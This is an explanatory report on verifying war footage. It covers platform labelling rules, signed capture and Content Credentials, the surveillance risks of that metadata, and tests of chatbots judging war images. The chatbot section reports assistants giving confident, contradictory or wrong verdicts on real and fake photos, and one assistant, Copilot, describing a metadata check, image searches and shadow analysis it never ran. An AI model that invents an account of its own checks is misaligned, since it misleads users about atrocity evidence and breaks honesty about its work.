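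Meta defended leaving the video up without a label. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) explains that the company removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm and tries to limit the spread of other kinds. Meta also told the Board that no outside expert had flagged the post, but that is a poor test during a shutdown, when local experts may be offline. Meta had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran.

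The Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video, but ruled that Meta should have applied the "High Risk AI" label. By then the post was gone, because the Board's questions had led Meta to investigate the page and disable three accounts for breaking rules on spam and false identity, which took the page down. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money from its followers. Meta could have found these violations without deciding whether any clip was AI-generated.

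The Board made seven recommendations. It asked Meta to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, explain the penalties for failing to disclose AI use, and stop relying on outside partners to flag dangerous misinformation in a crisis. It also asked Meta to add provenance data and watermarks to the output of its own AI tools, show users any provenance data attached to a file, invest in better detectors, and use its high-risk labels much more often. WITNESS, whose evidence on internet blackouts the Board cited, welcomed the ruling but noted that Meta can reject the Board's recommendations.

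Meta replied on 8 May. It declined to write separate rules and said it already had a process for dangerous misinformation in a crisis. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Khaled Mansour, the Board's co-chair, wrote that Meta described three recommendations as partly implemented and was still assessing whether it could explain its penalties and use the high-risk labels more often. He pointed out that some earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years.

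Labelling more posts would have helped with the Haifa video, which fact-checkers had in effect already exposed. But it would be risky if Meta relied mainly on detectors, because the base-rate problem applies to platforms too. At the error rates in the newsroom example, Meta would put warnings on many genuine videos of an attack, and people who wanted to deny the attack could cite those warnings. The Board asked Meta to publish performance data for its detection tools by language and country, and separately for crisis periods. Meta should publish those figures before it greatly increases automatic labelling.

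Some Board members wanted labels to also reduce a post's reach. This makes sense for confirmed fakes, since a warning does little for people who have already seen the video. But if a label is based only on a detector's result, reducing the post's reach could keep people from seeing the only footage of a killing.

### X's rule and the EU's duties

In early March 2026, days after the war with Iran began, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that users who posted videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days. A further violation would exclude them from revenue sharing permanently. X said it would find such videos through user-written corrections called Community Notes and signals from AI tools.

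This should discourage people who post fake explosions for income. It does not deter a government or an activist who isn't in the revenue scheme, and it may not cover fake protest videos like those from Iran in January, because a protest is not an armed conflict.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has made some labelling of AI-generated media a legal duty since 2 August 2026. Companies that offer generators must mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-made, as far as technically feasible. Under changes that EU lawmakers agreed in May, companies had until 2 December to comply for generators already on the market by 2 August. Those who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The law's definition of a deepfake covers places and events as well as people, so footage of an invented air strike can count.

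The duty to disclose does not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A page that makes fake war videos for profit would probably have to disclose that they are AI-generated, but someone who makes one to share with friends might not. The marking duty exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the original. That should cover brightening a dark video, but probably not inventing a face from a 12-pixel blur, even though the user may think of that as sharpening.

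Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require platforms to label what users upload. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to public debate, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so.

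## Capture apps and Content Credentials: proving that footage is real

Detectors and labels mainly help people find fakes, while signed capture starts from genuine footage. A phone or camera seals a recording as it makes it, so that people can later check whether the file has changed. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, sees this as the technology's new role now that AI can make video that looks just like real footage.

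Human rights groups wanted tools to prove that footage was real long before image generators were good. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which makes privacy software, started building capture apps about fifteen years ago, partly because people were calling real footage from Syria fake.

### How a camera signs a file

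A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. A common kind, SHA-256, is 64 characters long, whether the file is a photograph or an hour of video. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one pixel gives a completely different one. No one knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

A hash alone would not stop a forger, who could alter a clip and calculate a new one. The phone therefore signs the hash. A digital signature is a number calculated from the hash with a secret key, which anyone can check with a matching public key. In this toy example the secret key is 7, the public key is 3, and both calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 33:

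signing a hash of 4: 4⁷ = 16,384, remainder 16

checking the signature: 16³ = 4,096, remainder 4

The check gives 4, which matches the file's hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, and the mismatch reveals the change. To sign the altered file, a forger would need the secret number, 7. Anyone could work that out from numbers this small, but real keys are far too long for that. Phones often use a different formula.

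Anyone can create a pair of keys, so the viewer also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate signed by an approved organisation links the public key to a particular make of camera or app. C2PA, an industry coalition that grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, runs the main standard for this. C2PA (2025) describes the coalition's public lists of trusted certificate issuers and time-stamping services.

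A time-stamping service receives the file's hash, adds the time from its own clock and signs both. This proves that the file existed by then, although someone may have made it years earlier.

The phone stores information about the file in a manifest, the unit of Content Credentials. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a manifest contains statements about the file, a claim that ties them together, and a signature on the claim. The statements may cover the device, the date and any use of AI. When someone crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed manifest that records the crop and points to the earlier one.

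Viewing software checks a file by recalculating its hash, testing the signature with the public key and looking for the certificate's issuer on the trust list. It also checks that the certificate was valid at the time on the timestamp. Google Messages has offered this on Android since September 2026, in a panel headed "How this was made". *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) points out that the panel gives a file's history but not a verdict on whether it is real.

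### Phones and cameras that sign

Leica sold the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced in 2025, attach Content Credentials to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app. The Pixel's support matters more for witnesses because they are more likely to carry a phone than a Leica.

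In September 2026 Apple announced its own system, Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the camera sensor itself signs the raw picture. The phone keeps the signed data as a digital negative. When the user wants to share a picture, Apple's servers check the negative, process it as little as possible and add a signature that is the same for all users. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that the feature was not available in China at launch, and that people in the EU could view reference images but not take them.

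Signing at the sensor closes a gap left by capture apps, which can sign only the pixels they receive and cannot verify that those pixels came from the camera (*Signing Right Away*, 2025). In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that checking software accepted as an unedited Pixel photograph (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*). Gregory considers Apple's method the most reliable so far, though it is new and works only on an expensive phone.

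Support for video is patchier than support for still images. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution, a service for photographers, covered only still images as of December 2026, and Apple's mode takes photographs. The soldiers at Zelevet and Mahbere Dego and the fighters in El Fasher all filmed video.

### ProofMode, Tella and eyeWitness to Atrocities

Three apps bring some of this to ordinary phones, and they differ most in who ends up holding the evidence.

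ProofMode, from the Guardian Project, WITNESS and the design group Okthanks, records sensor data alongside a photograph or video and signs the result. It supports C2PA and can use outside notaries to confirm when a file existed. People can use it under a pseudonym. They keep their own files, so no organisation has a central collection for a government to demand, but there is also no backup unless they make one.

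Tella is designed more for hiding footage. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) describes an earlier version that let people film with either the phone's normal camera or Tella's own. Both added extra metadata, but only Tella's camera encrypted it and kept the pictures out of the main gallery. The normal camera was quicker to open but riskier for the witness if someone searched the phone.

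EyeWitness to Atrocities, which the International Bar Association founded in 2015, collects evidence for lawyers. Its Android app records metadata with each photograph, video or sound recording and sends the material to a secure store run by the legal data company LexisNexis, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog. Once the footage arrives, soldiers cannot destroy it by taking the phone, and the store's records can be used to show that nobody has changed it. The witness has to trust the organisation with the material and needs an internet connection to send it.

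### One clip on its way out of a shutdown

If a woman films soldiers shooting at a crowd two days into a blackout, her phone can still hash and sign the clip, because neither step needs a network. But the phone can't reach a time-stamping service, and its ordinary clock proves little about when she filmed, because she could have changed it.

Google (2025) built the Pixel 10 with a second clock that the user cannot set. The phone synchronises this clock while online and can use it to sign timestamps offline, but only if the phone stays switched on. That requirement is a serious weakness during a long blackout with power cuts, or for someone who turns her phone off near soldiers to avoid tracking. Apple's sensor also signs an earliest possible time for each picture, and the phone adds a latest possible time when it can.

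Someone filming with an older phone can add a timestamp later, using a special C2PA manifest that doesn't replace the original signature. If they film on 9 January and get online on the 14th, the timestamp proves only that the clip existed by the 14th. It would not have shown when the three Kahrizak videos that surfaced that day were filmed.

She could get an earlier date by sending only the video's hash, which is all the time-stamping service needs. The hash's 64 characters fit into one text message or a short phone call, while the video may need a good connection. In a shutdown that has cut the internet but not text messages, she could text the hash to someone abroad, who would have it timestamped the same day. The clip could follow weeks later on a memory card. Texting the hash carries some risk, because a string of random characters might attract a censor's attention. To prove that the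 clip is not older than she says, she still needs something datable in the picture, like the monitor at Kahrizak with photographs dated 9 January.

Next she reaches a checkpoint. In Iran in January, guards detained people whose camera rolls held protest footage, according to Alimardani and Rigot. A hidden, encrypted gallery may get her through a quick search, but a guard who recognises the app may treat it as proof that she has something to hide. WITNESS noted in 2019 that some people avoid capture apps for this reason. The Pixel's built-in camera is unlikely to arouse suspicion, since every Pixel owner has it, but her clip is visible unless she moves it. On the iPhone, the negative stays among the deleted photos for 30 days after Apple's servers process it, so a guard might find it there.

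If she deletes the clip and has no copy, no signature can bring it back. WITNESS (2026) lists guides in Farsi on backing up files without the internet or a computer, and one with the sensible title *Should I use this documentation app?*

Passing the file by hand on a memory card does the least damage. Copying does not change the file's contents, so the hash still matches and the signature stays valid even after several people have passed it on. The credentials will not show who carried the card, so investigators have to ask. Alimardani and Rigot also recommend apps such as Briar, which can send messages between nearby phones without the internet, but the sender should first check whether the app passes files on unchanged.

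A relative across the border then sends the clip to a journalist through an ordinary messaging app, which compresses it and strips the metadata. The clip looks the same, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that any re-encoding changes the hash. The credentials are often gone, and any still attached no longer match the file. Sending the clip as a document or inside a zip file usually avoids this. Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication* describes a 2022–23 experiment, with Signal among the partners, to build ProofMode into secure messaging so that newsrooms could vet what people sent them.

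Most upload routes strip Content Credentials from a clip when somebody posts it online, and taking a screenshot removes them too. The standard allows a copy of the manifest to be kept in an outside store, where software can look it up using a watermark or a fingerprint based on how the picture looks. Such a fingerprint survives compression because it tolerates small changes, but that tolerance may also let a forger craft a different picture that matches it.

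At this stage, the best way to verify the clip is to use the original file on the memory card. If that file reaches a newsroom, journalists can check its signature and then compare it frame by frame with the circulating copy. The witness, or someone she trusts, should therefore keep the original even after the clip has gone viral.

### Why missing credentials mean so little

Very few images online carry credentials. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count by the news industry's technical standards body, found them on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) in mid-2026. The share was 0.09% in May, but the increase comes from only about ten images.

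*Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026) reports that nearly 40 Google products support the Content Credentials standard and have handled tens of billions of generated files, so supply is not the main obstacle. Many of those files will have lost their credentials in transit, although IPTC's sample may not include the places where most of them end up.

Measurements of platforms have focused on AI content because the companies had promised to label it. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, made 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated material. After a second audit in March 2026, IPTC noted that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Those images used an older kind of metadata. Nobody seems to have posted signed camera footage and counted how often its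 credentials come through, which is the test that matters most here.

By the odds rule, valid credentials change the probability that a picture is real far more than missing ones do. Suppose 22 in 10,000 genuine images carry credentials (the rate IPTC found for all images) and 1 in 10,000 fakes carry false ones. If a picture seems equally likely to be real or fake, valid credentials raise the chance that it is real from 50% to about 96%, while missing credentials lower it only to 49.9%.

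That could change if the standard succeeds. If 90% of genuine images carried credentials and no fakes did, an image without them would be 9% likely to be real. In a town under shutdown, where perhaps 1% of genuine clips arrive with credentials intact, the likelihood would still be nearly 50%. A viewer who applied the 9% figure there would dismiss footage from the witnesses with the oldest phones and the worst connections.

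C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* warns that marginalised communities and small news outlets may lose out because they cannot get the tools, or cannot always use them safely. Google still wants people to distinguish between media that comes with proof of how it was made and media that doesn't. It has a good reason, since research suggests that labelling only AI content leads people to assume everything else is real. But Google's approach could lead people to assume that unsigned footage is fake.

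In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed people six news previews each, with or without provenance labels. The labels made images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. A useful follow-up would test whether people believe an unsigned picture of an atrocity less when they see it beside a signed picture of the same atrocity than when they see it alone.

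### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature can establish that a particular kind of device recorded a file and that nobody has altered it since. The scene may still be staged, and the caption may be false. Even if the footage of the Rafah food queue had carried perfect credentials, people would still have disagreed about what the cheering meant.

A camera can also record a fake shown on a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised this objection as soon as Apple published its design. Apple examines the raw data for signs of fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether this check catches photographs of screens. Sony uses depth information to check that the subject was three-dimensional.

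A depth check can make genuine footage look fake. The clip of the strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran was a genuine recording of CCTV footage playing on a monitor. Sony's test would correctly detect a flat screen, but a hasty viewer might conclude from this that the explosion was fake.

Governments can sign their footage too, and they have better equipment and connections than people filming in hiding. If Iran's Foreign Ministry had released signed originals from Minab, Bellingcat could have checked more easily for cuts and reordered frames, but the school would still have been out of shot in the second video. The Rapid Support Forces could have signed their films of fighters handing out aid. Investigators should treat signed footage from a party to the conflict like any other file from that party, because a signature helps rule out later editing but doesn't show what the camera operator left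 out.

Signing would have helped most when someone claimed that a real picture was AI-generated. Erfan Kouchari could have answered the invented heatmaps of his Niloofar Square photographs with signed originals. These probably would not have persuaded his accusers, but they might have persuaded editors who were deciding whether to keep the pictures online.

### How credentials can expose the person filming

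The metadata that helps prove a clip is real can also lead police to the person who filmed it. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* explores this through invented scenarios, which Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length. In one, a documentary maker enters her name when she installs an editing program. By default, the program attaches her name to every file she exports, including a clip she sends anonymously to a press freedom group.

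Leaving out the name may not be enough. In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes identifying details from footage shot in a war zone, but the file still records which tool signed it. The organisation's public archive uses the same tool under its own name, so a government is able to link the footage to the organisation. The fewer people use a tool, the greater the danger. Suppose 30 people in a province have installed a signing app. A signature from that app narrows the police search to 30 suspects, whereas one from a phone that 40,000 people own barely narrows it at all. This is a strong argument for putting signing into ordinary cameras.

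Online checks can also create records of who used them. A time-stamping service may log the address of the device that contacted it, and some viewing tools contact an outside server, which then has a record of who checked which clip. Having a contact abroad submit the hash avoids the first problem. A newsroom could address the second by publishing the result of its own check, so that readers inside the country need not run one.

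A government could go further and require journalists to register their identity before their work may carry credentials. WITNESS warns that this would require no change to the standard. The government could present the law as a measure against disinformation, and footage from journalists who refused to register would look suspect.

Redaction is one of several protections that C2PA's designers offer. Because the claim refers to each statement separately, a newsroom can remove the coordinates from a manifest and leave the rest verifiable. C2PA records the removal in an update manifest, so viewers can tell that something is missing. Redaction only works on metadata, so blurring a bystander's face in the picture changes the file and counts as an edit. This conflict between privacy and verification is sharper in Apple's system, where a face erased from the normal photograph remains in the reference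 image.

Other protections concern the key. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four:

| Method | Can viewers link two files by one person? | Can the certificate issuer recognise the signer? | Does the standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous key that the signer certifies | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| New certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes |
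| Signatures designed to be unlinkable | No | No | No |
| Mathematical proof that hides the certificate | No | No | Partly |

A pseudonymous key lets a witness build a reputation without giving a name, but one mistake can link her to everything she has signed with it. The Pixel 10 instead uses each key for a single picture. Google's servers check that the phone and app are genuine without asking for a user account. Google says it keeps no logs that could tie a certificate to a person, but witnesses can't verify this.

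The last method in the table, a zero-knowledge proof, would suit a photographer working for a news agency in a hostile country. It could show viewers that someone with a valid certificate from the agency had signed the picture, without identifying the photographer, even to the agency. Paquin has built a prototype, but current viewing software can't read the proofs it produces. Until it can, a witness facing arrest may be better off publishing a copy without credentials and leaving the signed original with someone they trust.

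### Into the archive

Archives try to save posts before platforms delete them. In 2017, for example, YouTube's software for removing extremist material deleted large numbers of videos from the Syrian war, including some that documented attacks. Alimardani and Rigot recommend archives that keep copies in several places, such as Mnemonic's Syrian Archive, so that an attack on one server or a deletion by one platform does not destroy the record.

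The Berkeley Protocol sets out what an investigator should save when collecting an online video, including the web address, the page's source code, an image of the full page, the media file with any metadata, and a note of who collected it, when and how. The investigator should also calculate a hash of the file at the time of collection. Years later, a lawyer can recalculate the hash to show that the file in court is the one the investigator saved.

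The hash cannot show what happened to the video before collection. The Mahbere Dego clips, for example, were about seven weeks old when Tigrai Media House broadcast them. An archive that saved them that day could have proved that nobody altered its copies afterwards, but it could not have ruled out changes made during those seven weeks. A capture app covers that gap if the person filming uses one. The killers who filmed in Tigray and El Fasher had no reason to use one, so geolocation and witnesses remain necessary for much of the most important footage.

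### The convictions at Bukavu

On 21 September 2018 a military tribunal in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, sentenced two commanders of a militia, the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda, to life in prison. It convicted them of murder and torture as crimes against humanity, and of pillage and arson. According to WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*, the trial was the first in the country in which anyone submitted video as incriminating evidence. Some of the photographs and videos in evidence came from the eyeWitness app.

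The attacks took place in 2012, three years before the app existed, so its footage cannot have shown the killings themselves. It showed the places and the aftermath to judges who were far away. Daniele Perissi of TRIAL International, which supported the victims, says in *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time* that such images are sometimes judges' only access to a crime scene.

Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) calls the footage central to the convictions. That may overstate its role, since the law firm had worked on the app from the start and the other accounts also come largely from organisations involved in the case. The case is still good evidence that a court will accept footage from a capture app, and that the app can be useful long after a massacre, when investigators can visit without having their phones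 searched.

TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* explains that eyeWitness also secures the transmission and storage of footage, so that a court can trace it from phone to courtroom. Wendy Betts, then eyeWitness's director, said that documenting is wasted effort "if the rest of the chain is not watertight". Lawyers and campaigners have also used footage from the app in compensation claims in Ukraine and in submissions to UN human rights bodies, according to the International Bar Association's *Technology meets justice*.

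## Chatbots asked whether war images are real

After Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of small graves at Minab in March 2026, some people asked AI assistants about it. Google's Gemini mistook it for an earlier disaster in Turkey, and xAI's Grok mistook it for one in Indonesia, according to the AI Incident Database's *Minab Hermud Cemetery*. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War* adds that Grok named Jakarta in some replies and gave a different explanation in others. The photograph was genuine, and fact-checkers had matched the burial site to Minab's cemetery.

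Full Fact found that Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake image of the children's funeral as real. The image was probably the AI-generated burial picture Full Fact had already examined, in which several shrouds carried identical portraits.

Grok also gave three answers about one video of the bombed school. Chandra (2026), in *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, reports that on 1 March Grok told some users the video showed Peshawar in 2014 and others that it showed Kabul in 2021. When somebody asked for proof of the Peshawar answer, Grok linked to an NBC report whose footage looked nothing like the video. It then replied that everything matched "exactly", down to a silver car. Later that day it correctly identified the school in Minab and claimed a 100% match.

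One of the Kabul replies justified its answer by saying that only Iranian state media had reported the attack and nobody could verify it independently. That was a good reason to look for more evidence, but not to think the video was old, since state media are often the only early source during a shutdown.

### What the tests measured

The first large study, DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), draws on about 130,000 of Grok's posts about the opening days of the June 2025 war. It looks most closely at an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly Tel Aviv's, which had 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note corrected the video, 31% of the replies confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes gave contradictory answers within the same minute. Some replies cited the words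 "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, though the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

X, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not respond when NPR asked about chatbots and news that month, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center then tested seven chatbot models on ten photographs by professional photojournalists. The models were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) reports that only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer. GPT-5 did best, but only just over a quarter of its answers were fully correct. Naming the photographer is a demanding standard, but a reverse image search could usually find the answer quickly. More worryingly for witnesses, every model called at least one of these real photographs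 AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six of the ten.

ASL19's review of Grok in March 2026 collects failures rather than sampling answers, so it gives no error rate. Its most useful example is an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain and landing silently. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date when asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when asked in Arabic.

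Full Fact began a more systematic trial in February 2026. Just before publishing each fact check, its reporters put a neutral question about the claim to Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). In five months the reporters recorded 39 major errors, some shared by several models. Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so this trial does not give an error rate either.

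The companies objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer connection, not the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the image files. A model that receives only a link may never see the picture, but its answer should then make that clear. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale.

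Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the false claims were "consistently debunked" when Google retested the claims on the Gemini website. Full Fact's articles were already online by then, so the retest does not show how Gemini would have answered before anyone had published a correction. X did not reply.

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard got much better results. They took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and asked about each both neutrally and as if it were true. NewsGuard manually entered the questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled,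 all six rejected the premise. Google disagreed with NPR's method too, saying that many of the "failed" responses from its products contained useful context and that the questions were not typical.

### Real pictures and false ones in the same test

Most of these tests can detect only one kind of mistake. The Tow Center used only real photographs, so a chatbot that called everything real would have passed that part of the test. Full Fact asked about claims it was about to correct, so a chatbot that called everything false would have scored very well. Of the 33 errors Full Fact listed from before publication, only one involved a chatbot calling real footage AI-generated.

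The newer *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on both kinds of image, 377 showing situations that the evidence supported and 1,150 showing something false. The first two columns of figures in the table give the models' results when they judged an image without searching. The last two apply the odds rule to an image that seemed equally likely to be true or false beforehand.

| Model | True images accepted | False images rejected | Chance it is true if the model accepts it | Chance it is true if the model rejects it |
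|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 72% | 74% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72% | 80% | 78% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 75% | 73% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 97% | 89% | 43% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 71% of the true images, so a person who wanted to dismiss a real photograph could usually get a rejection from it. Its rejections are almost worthless as evidence, because an image with a 50% chance of being true still has a 43% chance after one.

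Without search, every model gave sufficient evidence for its answers in fewer than 10% of cases. Access to search and image comparison raised that share from 4% to 50% for GPT-5.5 and from 6% to 33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but hardly improved their verdicts. A small open model that Wang and colleagues trained on worked investigations gave sufficient evidence most often, in 52% of cases.

Good scores on this test would still not be enough for an investigator. Wang and colleagues label an image by whether the situation it shows is true, regardless of how it was made. The fake picture of people cleaning blood from an Iranian street might therefore count as "supported", because such cleaning did happen, even though the picture was worthless as evidence.

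OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, but individual cases from September 2026 suggest that the problem persisted. Novak found in *Never Forget, AI Slop Is Polluting 9/11 History on the Internet* (2026) that chatbots insisted an AI-generated picture of a rescuer on 11 September 2001 was real. Later that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly called an altered photograph of a White House dinner authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence.

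### Why a new picture is harder than an old story

The false stories in NPR's report had been circulating for up to seven months, and NewsGuard had written a fact check of each one. A chatbot with web access may only need to find and summarise an article that answers the question. There may be no such article for a photograph posted an hour ago from a town without internet.

The same difference appears within single studies. In June 2025, Grok posted more than 170 replies about a written claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, and it consistently said the claim could not be verified. It was far less consistent about the airport video. After the Community Note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times to say the video was fake, though a few replies still called it real.

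Full Fact's trial comes close to an experiment on this point, because reporters asked the same questions again after publishing. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture from a Ryanair cabin then got it right, but some other errors persisted. Grok still called a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant real, and two Gemini models still accepted an AI-generated image of the Earth from space.

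Chatbots can be fairly good at fact-checking posts in general. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a study in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker on 58% of 188 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59%. But in the paper's own sample of almost 48,000 requests to Grok, only about 5% of the answered ones were about whether an image or video was authentic. A chatbot can therefore score well overall even if it is poor at judging images and videos.

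### How the mistakes happen

Most of the chatbots that the Tow Center tested seemed to describe the picture in words and then search for those words, rather than run a reverse image search. One description fits many pictures, so this method can misidentify them. A ChatGPT model mistook a photograph of a house damaged by Morocco's 2023 earthquake for one from Ukraine because both showed a kitchen with a partly collapsed ceiling.

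A description such as "rows of fresh graves seen from above" fits pictures from many disasters, and the most widely published ones are likely to come up first. This probably explains the answers Gemini and Grok gave about Minab, though outsiders can't inspect how they reached them. Something similar seems to have happened with photographs of starving children in Gaza. DW reported that Grok attributed the photographs to a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen, in 2016, and repeated the error in French. Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?* reports that users then accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation for publishing one such picture.

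An early mistake also affects every later step. Grok correctly identified European details in a photograph of floods in Valencia, but it gave too much weight to a T-shirt that read "Venice Beach" and concluded that the photograph showed Venice, Italy. Every later search for the date and photographer was then based on the wrong flood.

The words around an image can also mislead a model. In the 2025 war, Grok cited accurate news reports of Iranian strikes on Israel to support an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv. The reports showed that strikes had taken place, but not that the video was real. Alex Mahadevan told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the wording of the question, which would explain why the language of the question can change the answer.

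One remedy is the prompt in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), which tells a model to list the relevant visual evidence and the text's claims separately, state whether they conflict, and give priority to the visual evidence. This works for a badge or a sign in a war photograph, but not for a date, which may appear only in the caption.

Models often guess instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with written factual questions. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates may not apply to photographs, but the wide range shows that frequent guessing is avoidable.

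A chatbot's guess about a photograph is particularly harmful when it comes with a made-up account of how the photograph was checked. Copilot attributed a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar to "John Smith" and placed it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. Its answer listed a metadata check, three reverse image searches and an analysis of shadows, none of which it had done. A reader who knew how verification works might have found this more convincing than a guess alone.

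### A better answer about the graves

Mahadevan advises against asking a chatbot "Is this real?" Better questions are what is visible, what is too blurred to identify, and what somebody would need to confirm elsewhere. This is good advice, but most people will go on asking the obvious question, so the assistant has to turn it into these narrower questions itself.

Suppose someone asked about the graves photograph on the evening of 2 March, and the assistant had run a real image search that found no older copy. A responsible reply could be:

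> The evidence so far points to Minab, Iran, this week, but it comes from Iranian officials and media, and I haven't been able to confirm the place. The picture shows rows of small graves from above, with machines digging. The earliest copies I found are from 2 March: a post by Iran's foreign minister, and a Reuters page that credits an Iranian government office and a news agency. Finding none older makes it less likely that this is an old picture from another country. A match with satellite images of Minab's cemetery would confirm the place, and a copy from before the strike on 28 February would prove the caption wrong. The picture can't show who the graves are for or who hit the school. I can't tell from its appearance alone whether it is AI-generated.

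The first sentence of a chatbot's answer has to contain the main finding and the main doubt, because many people will read or share nothing else. NPR describes a Meta AI answer that repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France, with no warning until the sixth paragraph. Wack told NPR that a caveat is better than none, but doubted that one so far down would do much good.

The reply also has to list only searches that the assistant has made. If it had been unable to open the picture or search for copies, it should have said so and given no opinion about the place. An unsuccessful search also needs careful wording. GPT-5 called a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza AI-generated on the grounds that such a striking scene would have appeared in the press and it had not found the picture there. That argument is even weaker for a picture from a place under shutdown.

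Once fact-checkers had matched the site to Minab's cemetery, the answer should have changed to "Yes, this is the cemetery in Minab", with a link to the comparison. It should still have mentioned the uncertainty about who was buried there, but that was no longer a reason to avoid the question.

Equal treatment means asking the same questions about every picture, whoever benefits from it. If Israel's foreign ministry had posted a picture of graves, the assistant should likewise have noted the ministry's interest and looked for an independent match. The conclusions may still differ because the evidence differs. A developer could test for equal treatment by submitting the same photograph with captions from opposing sides and checking whether the assessment changes.

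The test should cover several languages. NPR cites a study in *Nature* that found models were more positive about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, with a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. An Iranian who asks in Persian about a massacre might therefore get an answer closer to the state's account, although none of these tests checked whether this happens with images.

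### When refusing to judge helps a denier

Declining to judge any war image would let an assistant avoid all these errors, and would have been better than telling people that the Minab graves were in Jakarta. But the assistant would then treat the geolocated photograph and the invented funeral alike, and someone who wanted to dismiss a real picture could use a screenshot of "I cannot verify this image" as support.

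It would also remove one of the few places where people can confirm that something is true. Wack and Warren found that, of the posts on which Grok gave X users a true or false verdict, it rated 51% true. Those verdicts may be wrong, though Perplexity, another AI search tool, agreed with most of a sample of them. X's Community Notes cannot provide this confirmation, because the rules allow a note to appear under a post only if it calls the post misleading. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them.

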